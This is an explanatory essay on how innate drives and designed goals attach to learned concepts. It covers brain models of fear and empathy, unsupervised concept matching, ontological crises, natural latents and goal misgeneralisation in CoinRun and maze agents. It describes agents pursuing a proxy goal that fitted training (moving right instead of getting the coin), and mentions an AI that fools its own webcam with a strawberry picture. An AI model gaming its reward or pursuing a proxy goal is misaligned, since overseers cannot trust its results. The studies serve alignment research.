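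But removing false fears conflicts with the rule about unseen spiders. If the brainstem accepts the prediction whenever the detector doesn't fire, the predictor never learns that the bike was harmless, but if it doesn't accept the prediction, the fear of the spider behind you fades too. The model needs a rule for when the brainstem should accept the prediction. Byrnes suggests one in his account of fear of strangers in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. A small child is scared of an unfamiliar adult by default, but another brainstem circuit registers that the fear has gone on for a while and nothing bad has happened. The child relaxes, and the predictor learns to expect relaxation with that person.

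In proxy matching, Cannell expects the learned concept to replace the detector, and in Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, the detector permanently stops correcting the predictor after a few hours. The spider detector instead keeps training the predictor throughout life, so someone who learns that a particular pet tarantula is harmless may still flinch at it, just as people can know that an adopted brother isn't a blood relative and still feel some aversion. This training also doesn't favor "spider" over any other concept that matches the detector equally well. If centipedes set the detector off often enough, the person will come to dread centipedes too.

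### What babies do when they see faces, spiders and snakes

Newborns provide good evidence of crude detectors. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved simple pictures slowly past 40 babies, most of them only minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank outline. Mark Johnson and colleagues replicated the result in 1991 and found that this extra tracking declines during the second month. Johnson has suggested that the detector is in the superior colliculus and responds to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth.

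The detector may be even cruder than that. Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues (2004) showed newborns photographs of faces, some with the features rearranged. The babies showed no preference between a normal face and a scrambled one when most of the scrambled features were in the upper half. A preference for top-heavy patterns could therefore be enough to direct a baby towards faces, because hardly anything else near a newborn has that shape. Cannell also mentions the possibility that the brain generates face-like patterns before birth and uses them to train the visual cortex. In that case, the cortex might already be partly tuned to faces on the first day.

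Babies also pay special attention to spiders. David Rakison and Jaime Derringer (2008) found that five-month-olds looked longer at a simple drawing of a spider than at drawings with the same parts rearranged. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues (2017) measured six-month-olds' pupils, which widen when a baby becomes more alert. The pupils widened more for pictures of spiders than for flowers, and more for snakes than for fish.

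Babies' pupils widen at interesting things as well as frightening ones, so wider pupils don't show that a baby is afraid. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009) found that babies of nine and ten months reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. In a second experiment, babies looked longer at the snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, which suggests they readily connect snakes with fear. Still photographs of snakes didn't have this effect, so movement seems to matter.

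Thrasher and LoBue (2016) then looked for physical signs of fear. They showed babies aged six to nine months films of snakes and elephants, with a frightened or a happy voice, and measured the babies' physical reactions to a sudden startling stimulus. The babies startled fastest and had the lowest heart rates when they watched snakes, especially with the frightened voice. But they startled less strongly when snakes were paired with that voice. Fear usually makes people startle more strongly, and a slower heartbeat is typical of close attention, so the snakes seem to have interested these babies more than they scared them.

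Monkeys show how interest could turn into fear. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) edited videos so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys raised in a laboratory became afraid of snakes after watching the snake version, but didn't become afraid of flowers after watching the flower version. They weren't afraid of snakes beforehand, so the inborn part was a readiness to learn to fear them.

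These results fit the early steps of Byrnes's model, in which a crude detector fires and attracts attention. They also fit his choice of reaction, because the spider predictor learns to predict *physiological arousal*, a state of bodily alertness that can accompany either fear or excitement. In a discussion with Cannell, he said that monkeys are probably born with arousal at the sight of slithering snakes and that this tends to turn into fear later. If so, the detector alone doesn't make the spider unpleasant. Another signal, such as a parent's frightened voice, has to do that, and the detector mainly ensures that the child is looking at the spider when the parent screams. The two-process theory of imprinting gives a chick's inborn preferences a similar role.

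A study of adults provides direct evidence for the last step, in which a thought alone triggers the reaction. Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2001) told volunteers that they might receive an electric shock whenever a square of a certain colour appeared. The volunteers never received a shock, but because of the warning, the square made them sweat slightly and activated the amygdala, where Byrnes places many of his predictors. The experiment doesn't test Byrnes's explanation of how the brain learned to react this way, or his claim that learning stops during daydreams.

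### Reacting to what another person feels

A spider detector works because spiders have a typical look. Other people's feelings are harder to detect, since the same smile can be good news from a friend and bad news from a rival. Byrnes proposes that the brain reuses the predictors it has already trained on its own feelings.

In Byrnes's explanation, the cortex learns a concept of pleasure from the body's signals, and learns that pleasure goes with smiling. A predictor learns that the steering subsystem's pleasure signal is active whenever the pleasure concept is. This predictor learns only while the person attends to their own body. When they notice someone else, a detector for faces, voices or human movement fires and briefly turns their attention away from their own body. The pleasure concept is now free to respond to other things, and the sight of a smile activates it. The predictor then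 sends a pleasure signal to the steering subsystem. A separate signal indicates that the person is thinking about somebody else, so the steering subsystem can treat the pleasure as the other person's. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second and is as likely to lead to envy as to kindness.

The predictor has to stop learning here as well. Otherwise it would learn that other people's injuries don't hurt, and the empathetic response would disappear. Beren Millidge, a neuroscience and AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will automatically dislike the similar idea of someone else's. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that resemble each other,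 as people do about tofu and feta.

Byrnes builds one specific instinct from these parts, which he calls the compassion/spite circuit. In simplified form,

reward = f × a × e,

where e is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. A friend's pleasure is therefore rewarding, and so is an enemy's pain. Byrnes noticed that the same circuit would also make people want others to like them. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers for the detectors, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore responds most strongly to how other people feel at the moments when they are thinking about you. He had earlier believed that people mainly want admiration from those they admire themselves, but now thinks it depends on how important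 the encounter feels, as with a boss one only mildly likes.

In this model, the steering subsystem has its own signals for pleasure and fear, so it can respond when someone else seems to feel them. It has no signal for a saxophone, so it can't respond to the fact that someone is looking at one. Byrnes says that inborn social reactions can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what they see or think. This doesn't directly answer Turner's question about cheating. Someone who already regards a cheat as an enemy might find the cheat's satisfaction unpleasant, but something else must first make them see the cheat that way. A commenter on *Social drives 2* (2025) raised a similar problem about punishing people who break harmless rules. The wish for approval can keep such a custom going once others admire it, but doesn't explain how it began. Byrnes replied that social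 customs may first arise for other reasons and only later gain people's approval.

Byrnes is less confident in the more ambitious parts of his model. He calls the brain's division, its crude detectors and its predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about forced attention and reading other people's feelings, but describes his account of specific social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. Most of the brain locations he gives are guesses. One way to test the model would be to find the inborn face detector, trace where its signals go, and look there for neurons that are active whenever an animal thinks about another of its kind. Existing animal evidence is ambiguous. Rats will release a trapped rat they are friendly with, but Byrnes acknowledges that they may simply find happy squeaks rewarding.

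A reader suggested that people might be born with detectors for facial expressions, which would make most of this mechanism unnecessary. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social instincts. His model also starts with inborn detectors, but they include ones for voices and touch, so blindness would disable only some of them.

*Social drives 1* divides the rewards from the compassion/spite circuit into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

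| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting them to be happy | Approval: wanting them to like you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting them to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick a fight |

The circuit stays the same, and the new names describe its effects in ordinary life. The third version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still relies on crude visual detectors, learned predictors, forced attention and changes in the learning rate, and Byrnes still calls it a sketch.

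*Social drives 1* also describes cases where a person's sympathy doesn't match another's actual feelings. People can feel sorry for a teddy bear, which has the features that set off sympathy but no feelings. They can also feel nothing for a suffering person whom they see as an enemy or hardly see as a person at all. Byrnes adds that sympathy itself gives people a reason to bring about the second kind of mistake, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and looking away stops the unpleasantness as effectively as helping does. In that respect, sympathy resembles the goal of the AI system that puts a picture of a strawberry in front of its own webcam. Byrnes thinks people often keep looking because they want others to see them as compassionate, or because anxiety holds their attention.

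The world model also makes it harder to cheat. The cortex learns by predicting what will happen, so a belief doesn't change just because a different one would feel better. Someone who knows that her friend Sally is miserable can't just decide to believe Sally is happy. But she can look for reasons to think Sally is doing well, and if she finds them convincing, her displeasure stops even if Sally is still miserable.

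## Finding a concept by its relations to other concepts

Illness and sleep are learned concepts too, so a genome that used them to find the concept of death, as the commenter wanted, would first have to find them. Identifying all the concepts at once would avoid this problem. Someone with an unlabelled map of a railway network can often work out which station is which from the pattern of lines. Similarly, a genome or a programmer that already had the pattern of relations among concepts could identify each one without needing a detector for any.

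In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) tried this with letters. The problem is how to build in a reaction to a concept without knowing what form the input will take. They started with a beaver that people had raised indoors since infancy, which built a dam out of household objects though nobody had taught it how. A fixed circuit from the eyes to the muscles could explain this, but it would presumably fail if the visual signals arrived in a different part of the brain. Learning brains seem to cope with that, since the part of a newborn ferret's cortex that normally handles sound may be able to learn to process visual signals.

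### Reading an unknown font without labels

In the experiment, a network receives text from the English Wikipedia, without spaces or punctuation, as a series of images. Each shows one handwritten letter, either capital or small. The researchers scramble the pixels so that the network cannot rely on anything specific to pictures. They do not tell the network which letter an image shows, or even whether two images show the same letter. After training, the network has to react to the word "fnord", which comes from a 1970s series of novels whose characters fear it by instinct. In a harder version, photographs replace the letters, with apples for "a", beds for "f" and buses for "n".

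This would be an easy cipher to solve if one could first sort the images into 26 groups by appearance. But a handwritten "a" and "o" often look more alike than a crossed and an uncrossed "z". When Pickett and colleagues sorted the images with a standard method and matched the groups to letters in the best possible way, only 29% of the images got the right letter.

The solution has two parts. The first, the *encoder*, is a small network that starts with random connections, takes in the 784 pixels of an image and produces 26 probabilities, one for each letter. The second is a fixed table of how often each letter follows every other letter in English. For example, the letter after a "t" is an "h" 14% of the time.

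Training compares two guesses about each image. The encoder makes the first guess, e, from the image itself. The second guess, d, comes from the table and from the encoder's guess about the previous image:

d(y) = Σₓ e_prev(x) · T(y | x),

where T(y | x) is the table's probability that letter y follows letter x. If the encoder is certain that the previous image was a "t", d gives "h" a probability of 0.14. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the two guesses fit together.

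The encoder could make them agree perfectly by ignoring the images and always giving the overall letter frequencies. The training loss has to rule this out, so it measures how well d picks out the right image from the whole batch of about a million:

loss = −average over i of log Σⱼ [ dᵢ(j) · eᵢ(j) / Σₖ eₖ(j) ],

where i and k stand for images and j for letters. An encoder that gives the same answer for every image does no better here than picking an image at random. A correct encoder does better because some letters are more common after certain others. About 3.7% of all letters are an "h", against 14% of the letters after a "t", so after a "t" the table makes a real "h" almost four times as easy to pick out as chance would. If the encoder took the "h" for an "l", it would lose this advantage, because "l" seldom follows "t".

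Single-letter frequencies aren't enough to identify letters. "H" and "l" are almost equally common on Wikipedia, so an encoder that used only letter frequencies could swap them without penalty. Pickett and colleagues trained two such encoders, and both classified about 4.4% of the letters correctly, hardly more than the 3.8% expected by chance.

Even with the table, most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters. The researchers therefore trained 64 encoders from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To check the loss of the correct assignment, they also trained an encoder with labels, and it reached a far lower loss than the stuck runs. So the loss favours the correct assignment, but training has difficulty finding it.

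To detect "fnord", a fixed rule adds up the log probabilities that five images in a row are "f", "n", "o", "r" and "d", and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Pickett and colleagues set the threshold using the fact that half the test strings were "fnord". The system had this proportion built in as well as the table, though it never learned which strings were "fnord".

| Test | Handwritten letters | Photographs | Chance |
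|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "fnord" | 99.9% | 85.5% | 50% |
| Detecting 2,000 other strings (average) | 99.1% | 83.7% | 50% |
| Classifying single images | 82.14% | 23–24% | 3.8% |
| Classifying single images, same encoder trained with labels | 82.26% | 33.4% | 3.8% |

With handwriting, labels would have improved the encoder by only about 0.1 percentage points, so its small size probably limited it, not the missing labels. Labels did make a real difference with photographs.

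An encoder that gets three out of four photographs wrong can still detect "fnord" 85% of the time because it recognises most of the word's letters. The encoders learned common letters first, and the best one for photographs recognised 12 letters more than half the time, including "n", "o", "r" and "d" but not "f". Recognising four of the five letters is usually enough, because the other test strings were ordinary text and few of them resembled "fnord". A test with strings such as "fjord" would have been harder.

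### What the method takes for granted

Alex Turner argued that a genome can't wire in a reaction to a learned concept because it can't specify in advance where the concept will form. The encoder avoids this problem because its output for "h" has a fixed place from the start, and the table makes the concept of "h" form there. A brain could do something similar only if inborn expectations about how things follow one another guided learning in some part of it. Pickett and colleagues mention the human wish for social acceptance as a drive that might be inborn in this way, but leave open whether people derive it from simpler needs such as hunger.

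The method also assumes that the relations don't change after the designer records them. They didn't change here, since both the table and the text came from Wikipedia. The researchers list other kinds of English and other languages as future work. If the relations had changed, training would still have settled on the assignment that best fitted the old table. An unusually high loss could be a sign of this if the designer had also stored the expected loss.

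Some changes would go undetected. Suppose a spelling reform swapped "f" and "v" in every English word. The encoder would label each written "v" as an "f", its loss would be as low as before, and it would react to "vnord". That reaction would be right only if the goal concerns the word rather than the shape of the letter. A pointer that relies on relations picks out whatever has the same relations as the concept, so a chick with such a pointer would accept a keeper who kept it warm, fed it and called to it exactly as a hen does.

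The table would probably be hard to scale up. It has 676 entries for 26 letters, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words would need 900 million, and the human genome has only about three billion DNA letters. Pickett and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a trained language model, an option open to a programmer but not to a genome. The model would have to accept a mixture of possible words as input, because the encoder never identifies its input with certainty. A larger vocabulary would also make the search harder. There are already about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to assign 26 letters, and the researchers call it unsatisfying that such a simple set of images took three hours on a graphics processor. A designer may need only the relations among a few dozen important concepts, but nobody has shown that a partial table works.

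### Matching concepts that two learners formed separately

The relations can also come from another learner. In *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems* (2020), Brett Roads and Bradley Love compared sets of concepts derived from text, images and sound. Each concept has a characteristic pattern of similarities to the others in its set. Because this pattern partly recurs from one set to the next, a learner can match concepts across sets without labels. Matching becomes easier as the number of concepts grows. Roads and Love also found that the concepts children learn early are easy to match.

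Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched whole passages of text. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two models usually produce lists with no visible similarity for the same passage. The researchers trained a translator between two models, using a million passages processed by one and a million different passages processed by the other. They trained it to produce lists indistinguishable from the second model's, to recover the original list after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. Removing either of the last two requirements reduced its accuracy to zero.

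To test the translator, the researchers checked whether each translated list was closer to the correct list than to any of 8,191 others. This was true in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. For most pairs, the results were nearly as good on tweets, but on medical records, accuracy for unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 72%. Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only three of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed.

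*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses a simpler method that works better and makes it easier to see what the matching depends on. It sorts each model's passages into 20 clusters, then matches clusters between the models by their similarities to the other clusters in the same model. In an invented example with three clusters, the first model puts medicine and biology at a similarity of 0.8, medicine and tax at 0.3, and biology and tax at 0.1. The second model has clusters A, B and C, with similarities of 0.1 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. C must be medicine because its similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, which makes A biology and B tax.

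Dar's program scores a possible match by multiplying each similarity in one model by the corresponding similarity in the other and adding up the results. The correct match scores 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.74. Swapping medicine and biology gives 0.70, so the program can most easily confuse concepts that resemble each other. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times to even out such mistakes, then uses the combined result to find a transformation for the whole space and refines it. It put the correct passage first in 96% to 100% of cases, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The tests used only text models and one collection of questions and answers, so the result may not hold for learners as different as a person and a machine.

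### Whether large models form the same concepts

Matching by relations works only if the relations are similar in both learners. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One of their tests used 1,024 images with captions. For each image and its caption, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

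Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity measures rise with the size of a network's layers even when the data are random, and searching for the best-matching layers produces higher scores by chance when there are more layers to compare. The researchers estimated these effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then corrected the scores. The correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart those things are.

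Even that agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 pairs to choose from, two models can pick the same neighbour because no closer one is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs, and the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In the larger collection, a vision model given a photograph of a car might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model given the photograph's caption picks a caption about the same make. Two vision models still agreed in the larger collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

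*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this fall to the choice of ten neighbours, which lie closer together as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so some of the disagreement may come from the measures.

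Similarity between models is also weak evidence that they have learned the same things about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from how the networks are built. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on a lot of data develop similar useful structures. It connects this with the disjunction problem from the debate about frogs, because two models can have matching internal states even when it is unsettled what those states are about.

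These results are encouraging for learned pointers if the goal concerns broad categories or if both learners are text models. A designer could probably find the concept of fruit in an image model by matching its relations to other concepts with those in a text model. Image and text models agree much less on distinctions within a category, such as between an edible strawberry and a plastic one.

### When a learner replaces its world model

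A learner that revises its model of the world has to match its new concepts to its old ones. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature through the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the agent can't tell which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. A goal about sensor readings would still make sense after the change, but he rejects that solution because people care about the room, not the thermometer.

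He proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and scoring the result with the old goal. If U is the old utility function and φ is the translation, the new utility function is U(φ(state)). When the translation is uncertain, φ gives probabilities for several old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a translation in the opposite direction and requires that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what happens when it moves left, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A program adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

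De Blanc tested this on an agent that models its corridor as four squares long and then learns that it has five. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal was to stand at the right end. The table shows the best translation from ten runs, with a second goal added for comparison.

| New square | Old square it translates to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
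|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. An agent whose goal was old square 3 would go to new square 4, which is also one step from the right end. That seems reasonable, although it is unclear what "the third square" should mean in a longer corridor.

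De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same, and it relies heavily on this in the corridor example, where the agent can see when it has reached either end. The corridor example doesn't show another problem, which is that φ always matches each new state to some old state, because the probabilities for each new state have to add up to one. If the old goal was to make ghosts happy, the method would still assign a value to every state of a world without ghosts, when it might be better for the agent to notice that its goal no longer refers to anything.

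### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts may be safe to use in a goal because any accurate model will contain them. Wentworth and Lorell look for such concepts in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

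- *Mediation:* once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two chunks of the gas that are far enough apart have the same temperature, and anyone can measure it from either. Once you know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give practically no information about those in the other. So quantum physics may be less of a problem for de Blanc's agent than it seems, provided the agent's goal refers to the temperature itself and not to its definition in terms of atoms.

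The theorem is that if Alice's variable Λ is natural, any latent variables Bob uses will determine it, as long as they also account for everything the two parts have in common. Either part alone reveals Λ, so Λ is among the things they have in common, and Bob's variables must contain it. This redundancy is necessary for the guarantee as well as sufficient, because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice could then be sure of a translation only if that part alone reveals Λ.

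Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much the guarantee weakens when the conditions hold only approximately, using the example of a coin whose bias could be anything. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for an even chance. The theorem guarantees that a model containing only the coin's bias can recover that majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

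The guarantee has limits that matter for goals. A natural latent doesn't always exist for a given pair of things. When one does, the theorem shows that Bob's variables determine it, but not how to calculate it from them or which parts of the world to look at. Wentworth and Lorell's case that minds tend to share concepts rests partly on Huh and colleagues' results, and given the 2026 tests, those results support it less strongly for fine distinctions than for broad ones.

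They also don't discuss whether people's values are about natural latents, though there is some reason to hope so. As they point out, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so a child must have narrowed down what a word could mean before hearing it. Children learn the names of many things people care about in this way, including mothers and strawberries.

But people also value things that leave few traces. A museum wants the original of a painting and not a perfect copy, although nothing on the canvas would distinguish them. They differ in their history, and if the records are lost, there may be no way to tell which is the original. Redundancy then fails, and a machine could predict everything anyone will ever observe about the two paintings without having a variable for which one is the original.

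## An agent trained to reach a coin

A learner can have the right concept and still attach its goal to another one that fitted equally well during training. A standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to test how well AI agents handle unseen levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the left end of a level and has to get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the right end. Touching the coin brings the only reward.

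In this game, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always lead to the same behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of the two an agent learns. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, until the agents reliably reached the coin. Then they put the coin in a random reachable place in each test level. The agents still jumped over pits and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

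This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted a goal failure whenever an agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so they also measured how often agents would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen coins at the right-hand end hit visible coins more often than this, so seeing a coin may have had some effect on them.

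Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023). Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that just kept moving right and jumped at random. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding hazards better. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall even though the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

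Langosco and colleagues found the same effect in a maze game where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner.

### A correct reward and an ambiguous lesson

The CoinRun reward was exactly what the designers intended, since the agent received it only for touching the coin. But a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same score in every training level, so no amount of training on those levels could have distinguished the two. Unlike in the invented hen count, no detector mistakes count against the target here, so both concepts fit the training rewards equally well.

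The CoinRun agent scores poorly in the test levels by the designers' own measure, whereas an agent with a badly written reward scores well while doing something unwanted. The designers would therefore not have found the problem by checking the reward for errors or by looking at the agent's score during training.

### What breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, either because its features are simpler or because it gives more frequent feedback. Moving right is a simple goal because it works in every training level and doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin.

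Ease of detection matters too. In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it responded more to colour than to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, chosen arbitrarily. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relied on the green channel could react to a yellow gem and miss a red line. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could change the preference.

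Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed a simpler flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about 50% of the time but gems only about 20%. Some of the agents' apparent preference for gems may therefore have come from not seeing the line.

The order in which an agent learns things can also affect its goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, the agents were offered pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow line. Agents trained on a second object were still attracted to features that only the first object had. If the two objects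 shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model inspired by theories of how animals learn associations. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and then stops. For an agent that starts with no preferences, the value of another object is

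v(other) = L × (b · M · a) / (a · M · a),

where L is the fixed level, a and b list the features of the training object and the other object, and M is a table of how much learning about one feature affects another. With the numbers that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25%.

The same numbers show how an earlier goal can interfere with learning a later one. An agent trained only on red crosses gives the cross shape by itself a value of 0.67 L, while one trained on red rings and then red crosses gives it 0.33 L. This is partly because red already has some value, so the red cross has less left to gain, and partly because, in the fitted table, learning about rings lowers the value of crosses.

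The order of the training stages probably matters less than which objects the agent has trained on. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153 against 0.151. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204, and random guessing had an error of 0.368. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. This is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, but having so many similar agents partly makes up for it.

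### Whether the agents represent the coin

The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the actor. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues found a pattern of activity in such an agent that responded to coins. Once, the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98%. So this agent seems to have something like a concept of a coin, yet it too runs past the coin in levels where the coin is not in its usual place.

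The yellow-brown shape happened to be next to a wall, just as the coin was at the end of every level. The agent may therefore have learned to recognise a coin only when it is beside a wall.

Langosco and colleagues tested their own critic on 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. The critic had learned to predict the coin's reward from the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The actor might therefore not have pursued the correct goal even if the critic had learned it.

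The maze agent does represent where its cheese is. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. In a layer of 128 channels, each holding a map of the maze, they found 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

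Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the mouse towards a place with no cheese. But the mouse sometimes ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. It was more likely to go for nearby cheese. So the agent had a pointer to the cheese, but the pointer competed with a tendency to head for the corner.

### Training on cases where the goals differ

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and larger shares reduced them further. For *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The maze needed more variety, because the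 mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

A designer can add such levels only after noticing that the two goals might be confused. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a method called DivDis for discovering the ambiguity. It trains one network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled examples, and it penalizes related predictions across outputs on new, unlabelled examples. A person then labels a few of the new examples to show which output learned the intended goal. Someone training a coin detector might only have to say whether a coin halfway through a level counts.

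Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared the agent's observations with the training levels and produced two guesses about the reward, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person chose between the guesses by comparing a picture for each, and the agent trained a little longer on the chosen guess, it got the coin in 71.70%.

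This agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although the title of their paper calls the problem solved. They give no result for an agent that trained on randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how much better this agent could have done. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on the new levels, which may explain part of the improvement. Outsiders can't easily check the method because the algorithm belongs to the researchers' company.

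### Searching for the levels that reveal a wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use *regret* to automate the search for revealing levels. Regret is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score.

Ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the coin is out of place in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that expose it is no larger than the training's margin of error.

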